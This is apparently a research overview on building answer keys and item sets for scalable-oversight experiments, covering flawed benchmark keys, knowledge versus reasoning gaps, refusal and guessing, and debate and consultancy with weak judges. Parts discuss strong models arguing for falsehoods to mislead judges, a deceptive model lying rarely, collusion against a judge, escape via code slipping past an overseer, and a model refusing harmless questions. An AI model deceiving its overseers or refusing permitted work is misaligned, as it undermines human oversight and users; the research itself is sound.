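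An expert who solves a question without seeing the key tests the key much more strictly than one who only reads it through. When the key is wrong, two experts who know the true answer will both contradict it, and two who guess independently will both match it only one time in sixteen. But experts also make mistakes, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the expert or the key is wrong. Many researchers therefore use GPQA Diamond, the subset of questions on which, broadly, both experts agreed with the key and most of the non-experts failed. It has only 198 questions, even though the process needs six people for each one.

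Models now score higher than the experts. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by a firm that tests AI models, ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%. The experts' 65% comes from a larger set of questions, so it is the wrong comparison. labindex, an unsigned online index of benchmarks, lists the experts at 81.3% on the Diamond questions. That figure is probably too high, because the questions were selected partly by whether experts answered them correctly.

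The same index cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If the answer key were wrong on all of those, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 92%. A score of 96.3% suggests that the key has fewer errors than that, or that models have learned some of the faulty answers, since the benchmark has been public for years. Scores this high leave little room to tell the best models apart, and the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation. GPQA Diamond can still separate a strong model from a much weaker overseer.

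### Why questions that models fail have more wrong keys

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across more than a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how they made it. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote questions, with a prize pool of $500,000 to attract them. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, then tried each question. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped narrow these down, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

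A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes such a test, because a model that finds the true answer doesn't match the key. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. This calculation is rough, since many attempts were probably reworkings of the same question, but it shows how the filter can multiply a small error rate by five. Better models make the problem worse. If the models had solved all but 5% of the correctly keyed questions, the same 2,100 wrong keys would have been 38% of the remaining questions. The prizes added to the problem, because a contributor who made an honest mistake appeared to have written an exceptionally hard question.

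Several groups have since audited the answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, examined the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It disputed, for example, the answer that the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson, a synthetic element of which only a handful of atoms have ever existed. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with two outside teams of experts and a panel that made the final decisions.

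| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exam's organisers | Sample of 200 | Experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public set |
| The exam's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| FutureHouse, via The Decoder | Chemistry and biology | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 wrong or unphysical |
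| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The figures differ partly because the auditors used different standards. The organisers argue that one dissenting expert isn't enough to show that a question is faulty, since in several cases a single reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. They also let the question's author reply, which is fair, but the author has a stake in the outcome. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, more than 668 questions had correct keys, because in some of the 1,143 revised questions the experts corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

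Zhai and colleagues found that correcting the exam raised the models' accuracy by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer they had changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 19.0% before the corrections. Afterwards GPT-5.2 led with 52.5% to Gemini 3 Pro's 48.9%, so faulty questions can reverse which of two models looks stronger. Some of the gain may be an artefact, because AI models suggested some of the repairs and may have biased the new answers towards their own, although experts made the final decisions.

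In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

Separating items are somewhat protected against wrong answer keys because the strong model must get them right. A question with a wrong key usually falls in the "neither right" or "only weak right" cell of the four-cell table. The separating items should therefore have a lower rate of wrong keys than the pool they came from, and the "only weak right" cell should have a higher one.

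### Checking suspect items without deleting real weaknesses

The models' own answers can help find wrong answer keys. Stronger models do better on a sound question, so its discrimination, the parameter a in item response theory, is positive. A wrong key can make it negative. Suppose a four-option question has B as its key when the true answer is C. Weak models guess, so they choose B 25% of the time. Strong models choose C 91% of the time and spread their other answers evenly, so they choose B only 3% of the time. The chance of being marked right therefore falls as ability rises.

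A wrong answer key can give an item negative discrimination, but some statistical fits cannot show this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, steadied their estimates with a log-normal prior, which allows only positive discriminations. To find wrong keys, researchers need a prior that allows both signs, or they can check whether models that get the item right tend to score worse on the rest of the test. When few models are tested, some sound items will have negative estimates by chance.

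A question that every model fails can't show negative discrimination, because the models' results don't differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, used a simpler flag and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions had wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The others were hard, relied on images, or referred to other questions that the models couldn't see.

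Researchers should check flagged items instead of deleting them all. A wrong answer key can cause a strong model to be marked wrong where a weak one is marked right, but so can a real weakness in the strong model. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 refuses some harmless questions, and the largest BERT model fails on some correctly labelled items. If researchers delete all such items, the strong model will never be wrong where the weak one is right, and an overseer who always defers to the strong model will look better than they should.

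A safer rule is to have an expert or a mechanical check determine the right answer to each flagged item, and to correct or drop the item only if the answer key is wrong. Checking a random sample of unflagged items also helps, because otherwise the only errors corrected will be those that lowered strong models' scores.

### Documents hidden from the overseer

Experimenters can also create ground truth by writing questions about a long text, such as a short story, and showing the text to the strong model but not to the overseer. Anyone can check the answer key against the text. This method requires careful readers but no specialists, and it works for any question about what a document contains.

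Some questions about a text require interpretation. For example, careful readers may disagree about why a character leaves home. The text can also be wrong about the world, so the answer key records only what the text says. If the story has been published, the overseer may have seen it in training. Experimenters can test for this by having the overseer answer without the text. If it hasn't seen the story before, it should score close to chance.

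The main limitation is that the overseer lacks information. It might answer every question correctly if it could read the text, whereas people who supervise a very capable system may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

### Agreement among strong models

Researchers can cheaply label almost any question with the answer that several strong models agree on. But capable models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Zhai and colleagues might have experts recheck a question that several strong models failed, but they did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was right.

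Using a single strong model's answers as the key is worse, because that model then scores 100% whatever it answers. Suppose the strong model is actually right on 900 of 1,000 questions and a weak model on 600.

| What the models answered | Questions | Cell with the true key | Cell with the strong model's answers as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave the true answer | 570 | Both right | Both right |
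| Only the strong model gave the true answer | 330 | Only strong right | Only strong right |
| Only the weak model gave the true answer | 30 | Only weak right | Only strong right |
| Both gave the same wrong answer | 30 | Neither right | Both right |
| They gave different wrong answers | 40 | Neither right | Only strong right |

The circular key produces 400 apparent separating items, and its answer is wrong on 70 of them. It also marks all 100 of the strong model's mistakes as correct, although an overseer should catch these mistakes. An overseer who accepts every answer scores 100% with this key and 90% with the true one. A better overseer, who accepts everything except the 30 mistakes that the weak model can correct, scores 97% with the circular key and 93% with the true one, so an experiment using the circular key would rank the worse overseer higher.

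Using a model to compare answers with a key that people wrote is less risky, because the model can make grading mistakes but doesn't determine the right answers. Humanity's Last Exam used o3-mini to check whether each response matched the reference answer, allowing for differences in format.

### Ground truth about errors

An overseer can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. If a judge rejects a proof because of a harmless step and misses the real error, the judge still gets full marks under an ordinary answer key, though it may do badly on the next proof.

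For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore collected worked solutions in which experts had confirmed that the reasoning was sound or identified what was wrong with it. The collection covers medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. A model must decide whether each solution is correct or flawed and, if it is flawed, identify the error. A grader then compares the model's explanation with the expert's. In one set of programming items, every argument reaches the right verdict about a program but fails to identify the actual errors in it.

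This kind of ground truth can show why oversight breaks down on harder questions. If judges become less accurate in debates, they may be finding the arguments harder to follow, or the debaters may have discovered that false arguments work. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers who know the real flaws can check whether the debaters are pointing to them. The models they tested varied in how well they found errors, so a model that does badly on one of the datasets could judge a better model on it.

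Expert labels are expensive and not always reliable. Recchia and colleagues' annotators marked 222 of 319 medical items and 120 of 192 Lojban items as reliable. A solution may also contain several errors, so for mathematics and an extended version of GPQA Diamond, the researchers asked only for the first one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same in ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step. Grading is easy when the answer is a single step, but comparing two descriptions of an error takes judgement. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to make these comparisons, so their scores depend partly on how well it grades.

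### When nobody knows the answer

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that nobody had answered. It started with about three million such questions from 80 sites in Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Simple rules about age, views and votes reduced these to 33,916. Language models then removed questions that were vague, easy or impossible to settle, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose the final 500.

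The researchers had no answer key, so they built validators, which are sets of instructions that have language models look for reasons to reject a proposed answer. In the main version, a model first works out what question the answer would fit and compares it with the real one. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each check runs three times, and the answer must pass every time.

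To measure how well validators work, the researchers used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam. The best validator combined two models and judged 85.4% of the proposed answers correctly. The published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been right 87% of the time. The validator was still useful for saving experts' time, since 16 of the 40 answers it passed (40%) were correct, compared with 13% of all the answers. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because some of the exam's own answer keys are wrong.

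Of the unsolved questions, 144 had an answer that passed the main validator. People could check 91 of these questions and found that only 10 had correct answers. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validator didn't detect.

Simple validators also favoured some models over others. Gemini overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated each other's. A stricter series of checks with o3 removed most of this bias. The ranking of the models changed erratically from one validator to another, so Nie and colleagues warn against building leaderboards on validators alone and leave the final decision to people. (Other researchers use questions with no definite answer to test elicitation methods, which try to draw out what a model knows.)

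In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes settle a question that no person could. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof that the program Lean had checked, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Computer scientists had based many results on the hypothesis, so an answer key based on expert opinion would probably have been wrong.

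Few questions can be settled by formal proof. Someone has to state the question in a formal language, and a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone also has to find a proof. The question of whether P equals NP has a precise formal statement, but it was still open in early December 2026. Each proof yields only one test question, and the answer becomes public as soon as anyone announces it. Formal proof can cover mathematics, algorithms and software with a complete specification, but it can't establish whether medical advice suits a patient or whether a program does what its user wanted.

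## Finding out whether the gap is knowledge or reasoning

A question can have a correct answer key and reliably separate two models, yet test only whether a model has memorised a rare fact, because larger models memorise more of them. If most of the questions that separate the models are like this, an experiment in which the weak model oversees the strong one mostly tests oversight on trivia. Its results may not carry over to systems that worry people because they plan, program or reason better than their overseers.

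An overseer can often check reasoning that it could not have produced. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them. If a strong model instead claims that a certain bridge opened in 1931, the overseer has no steps to check. A false date can be as consistent and as confidently stated as the true one, so the overseer needs a source. This is why debate experiments separate questions about a text the judge can't see from questions where the judge sees everything.

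### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found in controlled experiments that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter (a number that training adjusts), so a model with more parameters has room for more facts.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) measured how closely a model's knowledge of rare facts tracks its size. The test has 1,400 questions, split evenly into seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge opened, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Nobody can work out such answers from other facts. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions, but about 82% of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty it was asked for, because a model can only write questions about facts it knows. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata,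 a public database, and from records of research papers.

Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of their size:

accuracy = constant + 0.159 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and a straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. For an overseer with 8 billion parameters and a stronger model with 800 billion, size alone predicts a gap of about 32 points on this test, even if the two reason equally well.

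Li also used the line in reverse to roughly estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a score typical of a model with 500 billion parameters is compatible with anything from about 156 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

Newer models had hardly more knowledge than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true trend may be zero. Scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning without noticeably increasing their capacity for facts.

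Li produced the first version (April 2026) with AI agents in about four days, and nobody reviewed it. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores and inflated the size estimates for large ones. Their corrections cut the estimates for the top closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later revised the paper. The figures above come from the revision, which drops 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers. The lack of improvement over time held in every variation that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, and this result is more useful than the size estimates for anyone selecting items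 for oversight experiments.

### A filter that builds in the expected ranking

Li sorted the questions with six reference models, ranked from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Most tiers therefore contain questions that appear to separate two neighbouring models, based on one run of each. Li also dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, reasoning that such reversals point to ambiguous answers. This monotonicity filter removed about 15% of the questions.

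The filter removes all reversals, not just the ones that come from ambiguous questions. Suppose two equally good models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, and each is the only one right on another 100, so both score 60%. A researcher who believes that model A is stronger then deletes the 100 questions that only model B got right. On the remaining 900, A scores 67% and B scores 56%. If the researcher had believed that B was stronger, B would have scored higher by the same margin.

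Selection visibly raised one score in Li's results. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90% of the sixth tier correctly, while the best model outside its family answered 72%. The tier consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already answered correctly, so Li treats the 90% as an artefact and gives no size estimate for the model.

The filter probably makes the relation between size and knowledge look tidier than it is. Li refitted the line many times, each time leaving out one model and estimating its size from its accuracy. Half of the estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the true size. But Li had already used the reference models to choose the questions, so this test can't remove the bias. SimpleQA provides better evidence because its questions did not go through Li's filter. Size accounted for 90% of the variation in its scores too, although only ten models had usable results.

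In an oversight experiment, the filter would flatter overseers who always defer to the stronger model, just as deleting suspect items unchecked does.

### Refusing and guessing

A model that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. Li thinks Sonnet 4 plausibly knew as much as its predecessor but could not show it. If so, many questions would appear to separate the two models when only their willingness to answer differed. Researchers may be unable to detect this from published records, because AIMS's *IKP*, a public grid of 170 models' answers to Li's questions, marks refusals as wrong.

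Models also differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two newer models in November.

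| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The first two figures predate an update that removed the easiest questions from the test, so small differences between them and the other figures mean little. A high rate doesn't imply poor knowledge, since GPT-6.2 Astra came second of all models in factual accuracy. The rate fell by 41 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by only 4, so a developer can change a model's guessing habits far more than its knowledge.

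Guessing can distort item selection by making one model look stronger than another that knows just as much. Suppose two models know the same 500 answers out of 1,000 four-option questions, and one guesses on the rest while the other declines. The guesser gets about 125 more questions right, and the other model gets none right that the guesser misses. If strength is measured by the ratio of questions only the stronger model gets right to questions only the weaker one does, the guesser would seem infinitely stronger. Blind guesses rarely succeed when the model has to write its own answer, but a model that knows roughly when an event happened may still guess the right year.

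A simple precaution is to test both models under two instructions, one that requires an answer and one that allows "I don't know" without penalty. If the weak model gets an item right when it has to answer, the item doesn't separate the two models. It also helps to score knowledge and guessing separately, as Artificial Analysis does in its overall index, which gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers another 5%.

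### Five checks on a set of 100 items

Researchers can find out why a weak model fails an item by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the model then succeeds. In a hypothetical set of 100 short-answer items, a strong model answers every item correctly in each of five runs, while a weak model answers none correctly in any run.

To test whether the weak model lacks knowledge, an expert lists the facts that each solution depends on, without the steps. In 30 of the 100 items, the fact is the answer itself, such as the year a journal was founded, so these items test only recall. For the other 70, the researcher adds the facts to the prompt. The weak model then solves 25 of them, which means it could already do the reasoning for those. Because the choice of facts can hint at the method, the expert should also include some true but irrelevant ones.

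**Allowing search.** So far, 55 items depend on knowledge the weak model lacks. The researcher removes the supplied facts and gives the model a search engine, and it answers 40 of the 55 correctly. If the overseer in the real experiment may search, these 40 no longer belong in the set. The other 15 depend on facts the model can't find. Search results are harder to interpret on items that need reasoning, because the model may find a page with the full solution, so the researcher has to read the search logs. Web access also doesn't always help, as non-experts' low scores on GPQA showed.

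The weak model failed 45 items even when given the facts. With the same facts and a larger reasoning budget, it solves 15 of them. When the researcher removes the facts but keeps the larger budget, it still solves 9 of those 15. Those 9 needed only more reasoning, while the other 6 needed both more reasoning and the facts.

Extended reasoning can help a model recall a fact it partly knows, but it can't supply one the model never learned. Li compared 30 models with and without extended reasoning on the factual questions. Extended reasoning raised scores by 2.3 points on average, helping most on moderately obscure facts and not at all on the most obscure ones.

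For the 30 items that the weak model still fails, the researcher changes the names, the numbers and the order of the information, and works out the new answers. Both models try the new versions, and the weak model still gets the facts and the larger budget. The weak model solves 6, so the original wording had caused its failures on those items. The strong model fails 4 others, which suggests that it had memorised those questions or relied on some detail of their wording. Only the strong model solves the remaining 20.

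| What the checks found | Items |
|---|---|
| The answer is itself a rare fact | 30 |
| The weak model succeeds once it has the facts | 25 |
| It also needs more time to reason | 15 |
| It succeeds after rewording | 6 |
| The strong model fails after rewording | 4 |
| The strong model reasons better | 20 |

**Comparing models of equal size** tests the sorting as a whole. The researcher gives the original questions to a newer model with as many parameters as the weak one. Going by Li's results, it should do better on the reasoning items and hardly better on the rare facts. Solving 12 of the last 20 items and 2 of the 30 recall items, for example, would fit the labels. If it solved 15 of the recall items, the researcher would have to look at those items again, since the newer model's training data may have covered their subjects better or the answers may not be so rare. The comparison requires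 models whose size is public, which in practice means open-weight ones.

Only a fifth of the original 100 items clearly test reasoning that the weak model can't do, even though the strong model answered all of them correctly and the weak model answered none. An overseer with a search engine would score at least 40% without help from the strong model. A researcher who introduced search and a new oversight method together might credit the method with that improvement.

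Twenty items are also too few for a precise result. If a judge gets half of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%. To get 100 such items at this rate, the researcher would have to start with 500 separating items.

The checks also don't rule out missing knowledge in the last 20 items. The expert may have left out a fact that seemed too obvious to list, or a technique so familiar that it no longer feels like knowledge. A second expert could list the facts independently, and the researcher could give the model both lists.

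Another option is to pair models that know roughly the same facts. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only 0.8 to 1.2 points above the ordinary versions on Li's test, although GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher. Questions that a Pro version answers and the ordinary version fails are therefore less likely to be about rare facts. But such pairs tend to share false beliefs. When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both answered a rare-fact question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. The median for pairs from different developers was zero. GPT-5 would therefore struggle to notice many of GPT-5 Pro's factual errors.

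### Rating the abilities that each item demands

The checks take several runs and some expert time for every item, which is a lot of work for a pool of thousands. Rating what each item requires takes less work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents a system for this called ADeLe. A language model uses written rubrics to rate how much each item demands of many separate abilities, including knowledge, verbal comprehension and attention. Other scales cover features that affect scores for reasons outside those abilities, such as how long a task is, how unusual it is and how hard its answer is to guess.

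The researchers then look at how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile with a separate level for each ability. The profile depends on the model's own answers, unlike an ability estimate from item response theory, which depends on which other models took the test. It can also help predict whether the model will succeed on an item it has not been tested on.

Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often make demands that their designers did not intend. A physics question meant to test reasoning may also require the value of an obscure constant. If the strong model remembers the constant and the weak one does not, the question separates them by knowledge instead of reasoning. Rating questions for both demands would let researchers select those that need a lot of reasoning and little knowledge, before they run either model.

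A single ability score hides this difference. Suppose an item requires both a fact and an inference, and the chance of success is the chance of knowing the fact times the chance of making the inference. One weak overseer has a 90% chance of knowing the fact and a 30% chance of making the inference. For another, these chances are reversed. Both succeed 27% of the time, so a statistical model with one ability parameter would rate them equally. If a strong model then supplies the fact, with a source that the overseer can check, the first overseer's success rate rises to only 30%, while the second's rises to 90%. Help from a stronger model would therefore look nearly useless in an experiment with the first overseer and very effective in one with the second.

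Researchers disagree about how many abilities they need to distinguish. Zhou and colleagues describe two earlier analyses of total scores on whole benchmarks. One found a single general factor, and the other found three, which its authors interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A single factor could explain most of the differences in total scores even if an individual item depended on one specific fact.

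Ratings describe the item rather than how a particular model solves it, a weakness the checks avoid. A competition problem may require a lot of reasoning from someone new to it but none from a model that saw the solution in training. Researchers could rate the whole pool and then run the checks on a sample from each group. If the weak model solves many items rated as pure reasoning once given the facts, the ratings are unreliable for that pool.

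### The case for keeping knowledge items

The knowledge items still have value, because human experts also exceed the people who rely on them partly in what they know. A patient may follow every step of a doctor's explanation and still not know whether two drugs interact, and a client can't tell from a lawyer's argument alone whether a court has since overturned a case the lawyer cites. Cotra's medical example of sandwiching also involves a gap in knowledge as much as in reasoning.

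Overseers of AI systems will face the same difficulty, since a large model holds more facts than any one person. They can ask for sources and check them, question the model from several angles to see whether its answers are consistent, or compare the answers of models from different developers. Researchers can use the 55 knowledge items in the invented set to test how well these techniques work, which they could learn little about from logic puzzles alone.

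The line between knowledge and reasoning is not always sharp. A chemist who sees at once that a synthesis will fail may be drawing on hundreds of remembered reactions. A novice given one missing fact would still not see it, so anyone testing for missing knowledge this way would attribute the gap to reasoning, even though the novice could solve the problem easily after enough experience.

The objection is strongest against studies that pair a small overseer with a much larger model, report one overall score, and draw conclusions about systems that out-reason people. It is much weaker when researchers report results for knowledge and reasoning questions separately. They can plan for this when they build the question set. For example, Artificial Analysis describes HLE-Diamond, the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, as half reasoning and half knowledge questions.

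## Testing whether a weak judge can be helped to the right answer

Researchers can directly test a form of oversight if they have a sound answer key and questions that strong models answer correctly but weak models don't. They have strong models argue before a weak judge and count how often the judge reaches the right answer.

### Running the experiment

The test begins by measuring again how well the judge does alone, because some of its failures when the questions were selected were bad luck. The unaided judge should also see the same options as the judge that hears arguments. Many debate experiments reduce each question to the right answer and one wrong answer, so a judge that guesses scores 50% on average. If the judge had four options when unaided and two in the debate, a judge that guessed both times would appear to improve by 25 points.

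Kenton and colleagues (2024) picked the wrong answer at random from the question's other options. A harder test would use the wrong answer the judge itself gave during selection, since the judge already finds it plausible.

In consultancy, a strong model, called the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can usually question it. The researchers run each question twice, once with the consultant assigned to the right answer and once with it assigned to the wrong one. They should report the two results separately. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant argues for the right answer and 25% of the time when it argues for the wrong one. Reporting only the 60% average would hide that the judge accepted three quarters of the wrong answers the consultant argued for.

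In a debate, two copies of the same strong model usually argue for three rounds. They can reason in private, but the judge sees only their arguments. Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second, and Kenton and colleagues found this bias was stronger in debates than in other formats. Putting the right answer first in a random half of the debates keeps the bias from favouring either the right or the wrong answer.

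The researchers then check the judge's choices against the hidden answer key. Since every method uses the same questions, they can compare methods question by question, which reveals smaller differences than comparing two separate averages.

### Why the judge could simply defer

When Bowman proposed using a weak model as the overseer, he noted that if the two models differ only in capability, the weak model's best policy is to ask the strong model for the answer and repeat it without checking it. This policy would score close to 100% on questions that the strong model answers correctly and the weak model fails, so the experiment would favour the judge that most readily accepts the strong model's answers.

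Assigning wrong answers removes that advantage. A judge that always agrees with its consultant is then right exactly half the time. In a debate, the two strong models disagree, so the judge needs another basis for choosing.

However, these models argue for falsehoods only because the researchers told them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might lie on one question in a thousand and answer the rest honestly. The judge in these tests has more reason to be suspicious, because it faces a false argument half the time. Kenton and colleagues also point out that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for the wrong answer. Since the rules force the debaters to disagree, the test can't show what happens when two models work together to mislead the judge.

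Researchers also learn little from assigned answers about honest mistakes, in which the strong model argues for a wrong answer that it would have given on its own. They can study these mistakes by letting the model choose its own answer, but they then need questions that the strong model gets wrong, which are in the lower row of the four-cell table. Separating items don't work for this because the strong model will nearly always answer them correctly.

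### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong score for oversight methods. They describe OpenTrust, in which the strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat any real oversight method on accuracy, even though it includes no oversight.

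They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1.

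Suppose the judge gives a true answer a probability of 0.8 when a consultant argues for it, and a false answer 0.6 when the consultant argues for that instead. The consultant scores log 0.8 = −0.22 for the truth and log 0.6 = −0.51 for the falsehood, so the ASD is 0.29. If both probabilities were 0.8, the ASD would be 0, and a consultant scored only on persuading the judge would do no better by arguing for the truth.

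The table uses invented figures to compare this consultancy with OpenTrust and with a debate in which the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8. The middle columns show the average probability the judge gives to the true answer, which depends on how often the strong model chooses to argue for that answer.

| Method | p_true | p_false | Belief in the truth, model honest 90% of the time | Belief in the truth, model honest 50% of the time | ASD |
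|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

OpenTrust looks like the best method when the model is mostly honest and the worst when the model lies half the time. It ranks last on the ASD in both cases, because the ASD doesn't depend on how often the model lies. When both sides of a debate speak at once, the ASD adds little to ordinary accuracy, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the researchers are scoring, so p_false is 1 − p_true.

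The logarithm can produce odd results when the judge assigns very low probabilities even to true claims. A judge that assigns 0.02 to true claims and 0.01 to false ones has an ASD of 0.69, more than double that of the consultancy above. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which avoids infinite scores. By their formula it equals 2 × (p_true − p_false), so the same judge would score only 0.02.

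In this small experiment, GPT-4o mini judged 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The judge's own beliefs, before it heard any argument, gave a score of 1.24. Debate raised the score to between 1.37 and 1.42, while consultancy lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.37. By the formula, the judge's belief in true answers under consultancy was only about 14 to 18 percentage points higher than its belief in false ones. When the judge heard a single argument and couldn't ask questions, the score was 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants also had a different prompt, which may explain part of the drop.

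The ASD still relies on models that lie on request. It is also an average, so a method that scores well could fail badly on a few questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the overseer could let an AI escape.

### Lacking a text and lacking ability

Most early debate experiments with language models used a reading task in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested whether the results held when the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. In three of its nine tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could quote from, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Five of these used only text and covered subjects including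 mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the sixth included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater in the main experiments, and four models served as judges.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden from the judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden (text-only tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
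| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly helped judges that couldn't see a text the debaters had, unless the judge was very weak. But every judge did even better when it could read the text, so debate helped partly by giving judges quotations from it. When judges had the same information as the debaters, only the two mid-strength judges were both weaker than the debaters and able to follow their arguments, and these two gained little or nothing from debate.

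Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because half the time the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer.

They also had the strong model argue for the answer it preferred. It chose correctly on 88% of questions about hidden texts, 84% of other text-only questions and 71% of questions with images. In consultancy, the model convinced judges about as easily when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly, so training on their judgments would risk reinforcing its mistakes. In debate, judges did a little worse than in consultancy when the model was right but much better when it was wrong.

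### When a critic helps

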